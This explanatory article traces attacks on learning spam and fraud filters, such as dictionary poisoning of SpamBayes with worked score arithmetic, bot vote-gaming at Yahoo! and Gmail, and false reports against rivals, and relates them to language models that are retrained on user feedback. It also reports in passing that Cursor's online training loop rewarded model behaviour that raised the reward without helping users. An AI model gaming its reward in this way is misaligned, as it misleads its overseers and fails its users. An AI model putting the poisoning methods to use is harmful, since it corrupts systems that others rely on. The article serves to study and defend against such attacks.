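# What the fight over spam and fraud filters implies for language models that learn after deployment

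## What does it mean for a filter or a language model to keep learning after release?

A spam filter sorts incoming email into wanted and unwanted messages, and a fraud filter does a similar job for card payments or new accounts. Both usually use machine learning. Engineers collect many past examples labeled with the right answers, and a training procedure derives from them a rule that the filter applies to new cases. Operators keep retraining a filter while it is in service, and some of the new training data comes from the spammers and fraudsters it is meant to stop.

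A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and AI coding assistants, is also trained on examples. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Some companies now update a released model's weights with data or feedback from its use. This is deployment learning, and it can happen in batches months apart or almost continuously. Users of such a model supply part of its training data, as senders and readers of email have long done for filters.

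### How a spam filter learns from new mail

SpamBayes, a statistical filter that security researchers have studied closely, shows learning after release in its simplest form. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), the program splits each message into tokens (roughly, words) and scores each token by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the token scores of a new message into one number and compares that number with two thresholds to file the message as spam, "ham" (legitimate mail) or unsure. Retraining repeats the count with newer mail included. If a seller of fake watches starts a campaign, the score of "watch" rises once enough of those messages have been added to the training set and labeled as spam.

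Without retraining, a filter's scores become outdated. Most learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the data a model meets in use will resemble the data it learned from. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that real data often drift and that an attacker with some control over the data can easily break this assumption. Spammers break it by disguising words or replacing them with synonyms, so the old word counts no longer match the spam being sent.

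New mail is of little use for training without labels, and the big mail providers get many of their labels from readers. Google (2007) described how Gmail used its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. A report changed the user's own filter, because Gmail kept statistics on which senders each person had flagged and used them to override the system-wide filter where appropriate. Gmail also combined the report with other people's reports on the same message or sender. Once many users had marked a message as spam, the system soon began to block similar mail for everyone. When a spammer found a way round the filter, the surge of reports alerted the engineers, who usually had new code working in a few hours but sometimes needed days or weeks.

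Fifteen years later, Gmail still relied on the same principle. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, wrote that it adapts to new spam tactics through machine learning "powered by user feedback", alongside signals such as the sender's IP address, domain and authentication. By Google's own figure, given in the same article, Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware.

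### Three ways a released language model can change

A language model does not change while someone is chatting with it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that a frontier model's weights are frozen after release, so telling the model that it did a good job does not change them. One technical reason for caution about updating the weights is that training on new material tends to overwrite what they already encode, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Change comes from outside the conversation, by one of three routes.

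The oldest way for a language model to keep learning after release is periodic preference tuning. An annotator, or sometimes a user, compares two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a conversation and a reply and returns a number called the reward signal. The number is higher for the kind of reply that people picked. The company then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and use the choices directly to adjust the weights. The company tests the new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and releases it in place of the old one.

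OpenAI described this kind of schedule in May 2025. In about a year, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. Each update involved new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on several reward signals. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company confirmed that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are among the signals it uses.

Meta has published a much fuller account in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight of them were released after the public launch in July 2024. For each round, Meta logged real conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and capped each character at 3% of the sample. Trained annotators then ranked alternative replies, and Meta used the rankings to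 train its main reward model. Seven of the eight public versions did better than the baseline in week-long tests on live users, by up to 19.4% on Meta's measure of how deeply people engaged.

That system relied much less on users' own behavior. Meta built predictors for several user reactions but found the data noisy even after filtering. It kept two, which predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used them only to help choose training examples. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), another Meta team reports training a reward model to predict "Love" reactions. Tuning against it raised the number of those reactions by 28% in live tests, but the team warned that such feedback is sparse and "occasionally adversarial".

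The second route is reinforcement learning on live behaviour. Here nobody need rate anything, because the reward comes from what people do with the output. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, used this method first for Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows none. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

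0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so training pushes the model to make a suggestion when the chance is above one in four and otherwise to show nothing. The model that came out of this made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. A keystroke by an ordinary programmer does the work here that a click on "Report Spam" does in Gmail.

The third route, stored memory, doesn't change the model's weights. Software around the model saves notes from earlier conversations in a database and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when a new question arrives. The notes often concern a single user, but they can also apply to others. In *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a demonstration by the data company Snowflake, a user asks a sales assistant for the number of orders in 2025, gets 11,450 instead of the correct 10,891,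 and clicks thumbs-down with the comment that the count looks too high. A second program drafts a diagnosis, and a member of staff confirms that the assistant should exclude test orders. The system stores this lesson, and the assistant answers correctly when a different user later asks about the first half of 2026.

That lesson passed from one customer to another without any training, so memory is not always private. It could still affect only the users of that one assistant, whereas a change to shared weights affects every user of the model, whatever they ask and whether or not anyone has stored a note about them. Gmail has a similar split between a personal record that affects one inbox and a common filter that affects all of them. The common filter matters most to an attacker who wants to affect strangers.

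### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The fastest published cycle for a full coding agent, as opposed to an autocomplete model like Tab, is also Cursor's. Its model Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's behalf. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out how the company retrains it on its own use:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and software in the editor records how they respond to what it does.
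2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and distils them into reward signals.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights in light of the implied feedback, and applies the changes.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of evaluations, among them the company's own CursorBench, to catch significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next round of data comes from that version.

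The whole loop takes about five hours, so a programmer can use several versions of Composer in a day. Cursor keeps the loop short partly to improve the model quickly and partly because reinforcement learning works best on-policy, that is, with data from the same version of the model that is being trained. Older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The batches must also be large, because any one user's reaction is weak evidence of whether the code was good.

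Cursor A/B tested the results on live traffic, giving some users the new version and others the old. For Composer 1.5, edits that persisted in the user's codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor reported them itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. Jackson and colleagues also do not say how many five-hour cycles the gains took. The same loop reinforced some behaviour that raised the reward without helping the user, and the engineers had to correct it.

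Step 4 is the only point in the published cycle where a bad update could be stopped before it reached users. The post does not address how much the evaluations would catch if someone had planted some of the feedback.

### How common is such learning in late 2026?

Near-continuous weight updates are still the exception. S&P Global (2026) noted in February that most generative AI systems in service do not update their weights as people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the normal pattern as discrete, controlled phases, in which a developer may collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, evaluate it and then deploy it. The initiative concludes that deployed models do not learn from user interaction. This is true of any single version but misleading over several, because feedback collected on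 one can be used to train the next, as OpenAI and Meta both say of their own products.

It helps to distinguish what companies have documented from what they have only announced and what outsiders expect. OpenAI and Meta, which run some of the most heavily used chat products in the world, have documented periodic tuning that draws on users' feedback. The detailed public evidence on weights that change several times a day comes from one company, Cursor, and its two models.

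Other claims have less evidence behind them. In February 2026 Elon Musk said that a new version of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, had a "rapid learning" design that would let it improve continuously in public use. According to The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026), he did not fully disclose how. He may have meant that the weights change all the time, or only that xAI would release new versions often. A start-up called Trajectory sells continual learning as a service. Its platform takes a customer's copy of an open model, gathers data on how well it does at work and retrains it automatically. Inc. Russia names the legal-AI firm Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia among Trajectory's clients. A client list shows demand, but it is weaker evidence than a published training cycle, and a model that one customer tunes for itself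 does not reach the general public.

Research on learning after release is ahead of the products. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the dominant approach to improving models "fundamentally offline" and proposes a loop in which a model consolidates what it learned in use, returns to use and collects better experience. On 27 October 2026 Google researchers published a method with a scheduled "sleep" phase that moves information from short-term memory into lasting weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* discusses what would follow if Google built the method into its models, though it is uncertain whether Google will.

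There are only guesses about where the practice will spread next. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that weight updates will take hold first in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback. Coding fits well, since a programmer either keeps an edit or does not. The commentary lists poisoning and rollback (returning to an earlier checkpoint) among the issues a team needs to address before it lets a deployed model change routinely.

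### A vocabulary for attacks

Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the standard way to classify attacks on learning systems, largely with spam filters in mind. They sort attacks along three axes.

Attacks on a learning system differ along three axes. The first is how the attack influences the system. A causative attack, or poisoning, alters what the system learns by getting chosen data into its training. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and exploits weaknesses in the finished system. The most familiar kind is evasion, which means crafting an input that the system misjudges. The second axis separates integrity attacks, which get harmful items through, from availability attacks, which get legitimate ones blocked or otherwise make the system useless. The third runs from targeted attacks on one message or victim to indiscriminate attacks on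 a broad class of them.

The first two axes give four combinations, and Barreno and colleagues illustrate each with mail:

- **Poisoning for integrity.** A spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless messages with the same words in another order. A filter that counts words and ignores their order learns that the combination is innocent, provided that it retrains before the campaign starts.
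- **Poisoning for availability.** The attacker sends spam padded with words from ordinary correspondence. Once the filter has trained on it, those words count as signs of spam and legitimate mail disappears.
- **Evasion for integrity.** The spammer disguises telltale words, or replaces them with rarer synonyms, until the message gets through. The filter itself stays as it was.
- **Exploratory attack on availability.** The attacker sends out a mass of spam with the victim's address forged as the sender. Bounces, holiday notices and angry replies then bury the victim's real mail.

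The third axis, whether an attack is targeted or indiscriminate, applies to all four. The second attack is targeted if the attacker pads the spam with words from one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, and indiscriminate if the words come from everybody's mail.

The scheme only partly fits language models. Barreno and colleagues confined their analysis to systems that choose between two labels, where an error is either a harmful item let through or a good one blocked. A language model produces open-ended text and can be wrong in far more ways. Compliance with a dangerous request looks something like an integrity failure, and refusal of an ordinary one like an availability failure, but a false statement about a company or a flaw slipped into code fits neither very well. The distinction between poisoning and evasion carries over unchanged. A user attacking a model with frozen weights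 can only craft inputs for the current version. If the weights change with use, the user also has some influence, perhaps very little, over the next version that everybody gets.

For decades, adversaries have been able to influence email filters by writing some of their training data. To judge whether that history predicts anything about language models, we need to know whether attackers bothered to write training data when they could evade the filter instead, how much of it they needed, and how far the damage spread before someone undid it. Each answer may depend on something peculiar to filters, such as the small set of labels or how quickly users notice spam in their inbox, and would not transfer to language models if it does.

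## How can an attacker corrupt a spam filter through its training mail?

An attacker can get chosen text into a spam filter's training data just by sending mail, without breaking into a mail server or tricking anybody into mislabeling a message. In the best-known attacks, the attacker sends real spam, the recipients correctly label it as spam, and the other words in it cause the harm. The arithmetic of SpamBayes, the word-counting filter described earlier, shows how a correct label can do damage. The same learning algorithm runs in BogoFilter, in the Thunderbird mail program and in one component of SpamAssassin, according to the textbook chapter *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019).

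### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes works out a word's score from four counts. Let N_S and N_H be the total numbers of spam and ham (legitimate) messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers that contain the word w. The raw score of the word is

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by N_H·N_S shows that P(w) is the fraction of spam that contains the word, divided by the sum of that fraction and the fraction of ham that contains it. A word found only in ham scores 0, a word found only in spam scores 1, and a word equally common in both scores 0.5. Repeating a word within a message doesn't change its score.

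A score based on one or two messages is unreliable, and an exact 0 or 1 is dangerous. As *Give up on*, a post on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, explains, a single word with such a score would settle the result whatever the rest of the message contained. SpamBayes therefore smooths the raw score by averaging it with a neutral value x, normally 0.5:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

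N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s is the weight of the neutral value (0.45 in the post). A word seen in one ham message and no spam gets 0.16 instead of 0. After 20 ham messages it gets 0.01, because the evidence now far outweighs the neutral value.

SpamBayes ignores words in a new message that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and uses at most 150 of the others, choosing those furthest from 0.5. Ignoring the middle band was partly a security measure. Peters (2003), in *Back to language issue*, pointed out that made-up words score 0.5, so they are ignored, and that counting them would leave "an exploitable hole in the scoring".

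The filter then combines the remaining n word scores with a statistical test called Fisher's method:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2, where H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w)).

Here χ² is the cumulative probability of a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and S is the same expression as H with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). If the words all have high scores, H is close to 1 and S is close to 0, so the message score I is close to 1. If they all have low scores, the values of H and S are reversed and I is close to 0. Strong evidence for both spam and ham makes H and S small, which leaves I near 0.5. With the default thresholds, SpamBayes files a message as ham if I is at most 0.15, as spam if I is above 0.9, and as unsure in between.

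### What 101 attack messages do to the counts

Suppose that a filter has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. An attacker sends 101 more, each containing a very long list of ordinary words, and they enter the training set as spam. They make up 1% of the enlarged set. Every word on the list now occurs in 101 more spam messages than before, out of 5,101. The effect on its raw score depends on how common the word was:

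| Messages containing the word before the attack | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ham, 0 spam | 0 | 0.99 |
| 20 ham, 0 spam | 0 | 0.83 |
| 200 ham, 50 spam | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 2,000 ham, 1,500 spam | 0.43 | 0.44 |

For the word in the second row, the calculation is 5,000 × 101 / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 20) = 0.83.

The attack affects rare words most because it adds the same amount to every word on the list, about two percentage points of the spam. That hardly matters for a word that already occurs in 30% of spam. But a word that occurs in 0.4% of ham and had never occurred in spam now appears about five times as often in spam as in ham. In this example, any listed word that had never appeared in spam ends up with a score above 0.5 if fewer than 99 of the 5,000 ham messages contained it, and most of a person's vocabulary is rarer than that. The word in the third row does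 not become a sign of spam, but its new score falls in the band that SpamBayes ignores, so it no longer helps a legitimate message.

Smoothing gives almost no protection because it guards against scores based on a few messages, and the attacker sends a hundred. The smoothed score for the word in the second row rises from 0.01 to 0.83.

The message score can change just as sharply. A short legitimate message might have ten words that count toward its score, each previously seen in 20 ham messages and no spam. Before the attack, its score is practically 0. If all ten words were on the attacker's list, the score rises to 0.99 and the message goes to the spam folder. If only five were, the score rises to 0.20, which is enough for the filter to label the message "unsure".

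### The dictionary attack

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning on SpamBayes itself. They imagined an organization that pools all its users' mail and retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over the headers, the lines that record where it came from. Every attack message went into training labeled as spam.

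Such mail can reach the training set in several ways. Some filters train on everything that arrives. Others train on messages that users label, and users will correctly label the attacker's messages as spam. A filter that trains only on its own mistakes is harder to reach, but the attacker may find a way to write a message that gets past the current version and then harms the filter when the user marks it as spam. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, thought that only the most sophisticated users could realistically be expected to recognize which spam might harm the filter.

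Adding a word to an attack message does not change the score the filter gives any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The attacker therefore has no reason to leave a word out, except to keep the message short. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best to include every possible word, or, in practice, every word in a dictionary.

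Nelson and colleagues used a public collection of 92,189 emails, assembled for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) from Enron's mail with spam added. They trained the filter on sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and measured how it classified ham it had not seen. For the attack, they tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in a sample of Usenet discussion groups. With 101 attack messages, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings found in real mail. A simulated ideal attack, which included every word that could occur, soon sent all ham to spam.

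The errors include ham filed as unsure. Nelson and colleagues considered those nearly as bad as ham in the spam folder, because a user who has to search through a lot of unsure mail gains little from the filter. The attack is indiscriminate and lets spam in only indirectly. They expected victims to give up and turn the filter off, after which all spam would get through.

Nelson and colleagues qualified the 1% figure by reporting how much text the attacks contained. At 204 attack messages, or 2% of the mail, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original training set, and the dictionary attack contained seven times as many. By the same proportion, the 101 messages behind the 36% result were 1% of the mail but about three quarters of all the text the filter trained on. Each would have been roughly half a megabyte long, at five letters a word. SpamBayes scores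 depend on the number of messages, not the amount of text in them. Anyone who applies the 1% figure to another learning system, such as a language model, has to specify whether it is a share of documents or of text.

### Blocking one expected message

Nelson and colleagues also tested poisoning aimed at a single expected message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. In this focused attack, the attacker sends the customer spam containing words the bid will probably include, such as the rival's product and staff names. The customer's other mail is largely unaffected, so nobody has much reason to suspect the filter.

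The experiment started from an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and used 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets. The simulated attacker sent 300 messages and guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Guessing a minority of the words was enough because the spam scores of words in the attack messages rise steeply, while those of the words the attacker missed fall only slightly.

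These numbers are less solid than the dictionary results. Twenty targets is a small sample, and Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, although 300 is 6% of 5,000. Barreno's thesis later reported a larger version with an inbox of 10,000 and 200 runs. An attacker who knew half of the target's words changed the filter's verdict on every target and sent 75% of them to spam. With the same knowledge, 100 attack messages misled the filter about 32% of targets in the paper and nearly all of them in the thesis. The inboxes and the construction of the attack mail differed, which may explain some of the gap. Both experiments show that the attack works with partial knowledge, but neither gives a success rate we could expect to hold for another inbox.

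These attacks all make legitimate mail disappear. An attacker can more easily use poisoning to get spam into the inbox if they can also have messages labeled as legitimate, which Nelson and colleagues had ruled out for these tests. A later chapter, *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009), added a third attack that did deliver spam.

### The argument over "Bayesian poisoning"

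People in the anti-spam business had been arguing for years about such attacks, which they called "Bayesian poisoning" because filters like SpamBayes are based on Bayesian probability theory. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions followed commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, claimed that it had little or no effect. Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay had made Bayesian filtering popular, also claimed that it had little or no effect. He argued that the words most typical of a person's legitimate mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, differ for everyone and that spammers cannot find them out.

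Part of the trouble was that "poisoning" covered two different things. Many people used it for padding a spam message with innocent words to get that one message through. That is evasion, because it works even on a filter that never trains again. Graham-Cumming separated it from attacks that turn innocent words into signs of spam, so that the filter blocks legitimate mail. Graham's argument works well against padding, where the spammer needs words strongly associated with one person's ham, but less well against a dictionary attack, where the attacker includes 90,000 words without knowing which of them matter.

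The evidence on padding was mostly reassuring. When Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through his filter. To find words that worked, he had to send 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a hidden image that let him detect whether the message was delivered. In a 2004 study, Gregory Wittel and Felix Wu did get spam past SpamBayes by adding just 50 common words, which puzzled the filter's developers. Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected that the filter should have scored most such words between 0.4 and 0.6 and ignored them. Other critics noted that the test messages had very little header information, which real filters rely on heavily.

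Less work had been done on corrupting the training itself, but it had shown that such an attack could succeed. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. To each spam message they added 102 words drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common in English. The filter then caught every spam message, but its precision, the share of messages filed as spam that really were spam, fell from 85% to 67%. This means roughly 235 legitimate messages were misfiled as spam, instead of 87. With a filter that first discarded uninformative words, precision fell from 94% to 84%. In a presentation about attacks on Bayesian filters, SpamAssassin's developers listed this one as "an attack that does work", provided that users could be made to train on the spam (SpamAssassin, 2004).

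Stern and colleagues nevertheless doubted that anyone would carry out such an attack. They had altered all the spam, so a real attack would need all the biggest spammers to cooperate. Each would have a reason to cheat, because the added words made spam easier to catch, and a spammer who left them out would reach more inboxes than the competition. Filters with a long history of clean mail would also change slowly. Four years later, the dictionary attack used far longer messages and rarer words, so a single sender could corrupt a filter with 101 messages. The focused attack also removed the reason to cheat, since its sender wants to stop a rival's message and has nothing to advertise.

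Graham-Cumming also tried his own attack on a filter that trained on every message using its own classifications. He sent it spam messages whose only text was a random eight-letter word. Each one increased the total number of spam messages without adding to the count of any real spam word, so the scores of real spam words gradually fell. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

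Five months later he helped show how much that verdict depended on a filter's design. POPFile, his project's filter, counted every repetition of a word, while SpamBayes counts only the messages containing it. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took a spam message that POPFile had caught and added the word "one" 1,000 times. "One" was only slightly more common in ham than in spam, but the repetitions outweighed everything else in the message, and it got through.

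The more serious damage came when the user corrected the mistake. Relabeling such a message as spam added 1,000 to the spam count of the repeated word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three messages, padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", and relabeled each as spam, as POPFile encouraged users to do. POPFile then classed a friendly note as spam, though it had previously classed the same note as ham with near certainty. The note thanked someone for an email and promised to look at it next week. They had picked the three words to match that note, so the test shows what a targeted attack could do, not how often random words would succeed. A cap on how much one message can add to a word's count would prevent this attack. Still, it took only three correctly labeled messages, compared with the hundreds of thousands in Graham-Cumming's earlier test.

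### How filter developers replied

Justin Mason, who worked on SpamAssassin and co-wrote the 2004 study with Stern, sent the Nelson paper to the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) asked how big the messages had to be for so few of them to matter, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter would learn from any one message.

A limit like that would have made the dictionary attack require much more mail. If SpamBayes learned from only 1,000 words per message, an attacker would need 90 messages to cover the Usenet list once, and about 9,000 to add 101 to the count of every word on it, which is nearly as many messages as the whole original training set. The limit would do little against the focused attack, which needs only the words of a single email.

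Mason also thought it might be worth adopting the defense Nelson and colleagues had proposed, which tests how each message affects the filter's accuracy before training on it. Van Gasse (2008), a user replying on the same list, said he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. Neither of them disputed the experiment. Mason mainly questioned whether the attack mattered in practice, because it closely resembled the one he had helped publish in 2004, and he had not seen spammers use that attack in the four years since.

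## Did real attackers poison working filters, and how often?

Attackers did poison filters in daily use, but the best-documented ones used a different method from the laboratory studies. Nelson and colleagues had assumed that recipients would correctly label the attack mail as spam, so their attack relied on the words in the mail. The real attackers sent ordinary spam and falsified its labels, using email accounts they had taken over to tell the provider that the spam was wanted. Spammers earn money only from messages that people see, so this suited them better than a dictionary attack, which makes the filter block legitimate mail.

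### Bots that voted "not spam"

False labels do the most harm when there are few honest ones. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues noted in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009) that most users of open webmail systems such as Yahoo! Mail and Gmail label very little of their mail. In a hypothetical example, if a spam campaign reaches a million people and one in a thousand reports it, the provider gets 1,000 spam reports. If every vote counted the same, the spammer could cancel those reports with 1,000 accounts that each received the message and voted "not spam".

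Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found spammers poisoning the filter at a large webmail provider and called it a vote-gaming attack. The spammers already used bots to send spam from hacked webmail accounts. The bots then also voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in those accounts. The filter counted the votes as evidence that the messages were legitimate, so the internet addresses that sent them could keep sending spam for longer.

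Existing clustering methods, which group accounts by similar behavior, looked for hijacked accounts that sent spam. An account that only votes gives these methods little evidence, and a single "not spam" click looks the same whether it comes from a bot or from a person retrieving a newsletter from the spam folder. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore grouped accounts by how they voted. In his doctoral thesis, *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, Ramachandran (2011) argued that coordination should generally expose bots because a bot cannot act independently of the others in its network.

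In four months of voting data, the method identified 1.1 million "potentially compromised" accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. Ramachandran and colleagues rated it nearly ten times as effective as the existing methods. A false-positive rate is normally the share of innocent accounts wrongly flagged, so even a low rate can produce many errors at a big provider. At 0.17%, the method would wrongly flag 170,000 of every 100 million innocent accounts checked. The 1.1 million is therefore best read as an estimate of the attack's scale.

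A second figure suggests how much of the feedback was false. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, examined four months of Yahoo! Mail data from 2009. They reported that 63% of all "not spam" votes came from users who had never cast a "spam" vote (quoted in Conversable Economist, *The Economics of Spam*, 2012), which they called suspicious. Some of these users may have been honest people who deleted spam without reporting it and opened the spam folder only to retrieve a lost message. But even if half of the suspicious votes were genuine, attackers would have cast almost a third of all "not spam" votes.

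These two findings are probably not independent evidence. Rao and Reiley credited the 63% to colleagues at Yahoo!, and Dasgupta and Weinberger, two of the vote-gaming paper's four authors, had been at Yahoo! Research in 2009. Both findings also cover four months of votes, so they may well describe the same data. That still leaves one well-documented case, based on a provider's own records, of attackers supplying false training labels on a large scale. The number of accounts doesn't show how much extra spam reached people as a result.

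### Four attempts on Gmail

Google has reported the same tactic. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. There were at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He called the tactic model skewing, because the attacker tries to shift the boundary the filter has learned between good mail and bad.

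This first-hand account from Google shows that the attacks were still happening eight years after the Yahoo! data. But Bursztein does not say how many false reports each attempt involved, how many accounts made them, whether any extra spam got through, or what the attempts cost either side. He refers to them only as attempts, and in the same post he describes checks that could have stopped them before a new filter went into service. Google also kept using the feedback, which Kumaran still described in 2022 as central to how Gmail adapts. The attacks had evidently not made users' reports worthless, though they could still have done damage for a few days.

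Other writers have since cited the Gmail episode as the standard example of poisoning, including the security company Kaspersky in Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*. The underlying evidence is one paragraph and a chart in a 2018 blog post, and the repeated citations make the attack seem more common than that evidence shows.

### False reports against legitimate parties

If abuse reports count against a sender, a seller or an app, anyone who wants to harm one can use the same buttons to file false reports. Bursztein called this feedback weaponization and listed it as the second type of poisoning that Google saw in practice. He said attackers do it to take down competitors, get revenge or cover their tracks.

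In his clearest example, from 2017, a group of users of the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores to lower its ranking. He also reproduced a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. He said that in countless cases, attackers bought fake popularity for somebody else's legitimate content, either to hide which content they were really promoting or to get Google to penalize an innocent person for cheating.

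These cases show that people will abuse a feedback system for reasons unrelated to selling anything. They are weaker evidence of poisoning in the strict sense. An app's star rating can fall because the store averages in the new ratings, without any model having learned from them. The forum post shows that someone was offering or seeking the method, but not that a rival lost customers because of it.

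The same abuse might also affect email. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz studied how an attacker could train spam filters to suppress the invitations that voters receive in an online election. Securelist describes a test in which Kaspersky's researchers attacked DeepQuarantine, a part of the company's own spam filter that holds back suspicious mail for a second check. They imagined an attacker who sends obvious spam with technical headers like those of a rival firm. The rest of the filter correctly labels it as spam, DeepQuarantine trains on those labels, and it starts to hold back the rival's genuine mail. This attack doesn't require anyone to file a false report. Neither work describes a case from the field.

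### Did Kaspersky poison its rivals' antivirus software?

The most serious accusation of this kind concerns antivirus companies, which share samples of malicious files and often rely on one another's verdicts. In August 2015 Reuters reported claims by two former Kaspersky Lab employees that the company had spent more than a decade tricking competitors' products into treating harmless files as malware (iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*). They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said that some of these products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. Eugene Kaspersky, the co-founder, allegedly ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller firms that he thought were copying his software. Dark Reading (2015) reports that the alleged attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013.

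The alleged method was more elaborate than mislabeling a file. According to *Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors' products*, Kaspersky employees reverse-engineered rival products to learn how they recognized malware, then built junk files with the same signature as common, harmless ones. A rival that added the junk file to its list of threats would then flag the harmless file too. The article noted that Reuters gave few details about, for example, which files the attackers had picked.

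On the day of the report, Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign to cause false positives at competitors, and it called the accusations from "anonymous, disgruntled ex-employees" meritless.

There is better evidence that the trick would have worked. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) recounts a test that Kaspersky publicized in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal, a service that passes security companies' verdicts on to other companies, that Kaspersky had detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared the files dangerous. Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, ran a similar test. It sent slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and told them the files were clean. Seven products flagged them as malicious at once, and a week later half of the antivirus products did.

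Someone may also have carried out a real attack. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* notes that AVG, Microsoft and others had already described a campaign to create false positives, without naming a culprit. Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, was not convinced that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone. He told KrebsOnSecurity that a company that analyzed every file itself could not be fooled this way, and he questioned the timing of the anonymous claims, which came as relations between Russia and the United States were worsening. Sharov had run a similar experiment, which gave him some reason to interpret Kaspersky's actions charitably, but he was also defending a competitor. The weakness in the shared verdicts is well established and a real campaign is plausible, but the claim that Kaspersky was responsible rests on two anonymous sources, and the company flatly denied it.

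### Evasion was the everyday attack

Most attackers seem to have concentrated on getting past the current filter. Bursztein wrote that adversaries "constantly" probe filters with new inputs, but he attributed the skewing of Gmail's filter to some of the most advanced groups. He described rapid growth in underground services, some with a warranty, that tested malicious files against all the antivirus products or disguised the files until none detected them. One spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical attachments and hid a list of reputable web domains in an earlier one to make the message look legitimate to the filter.

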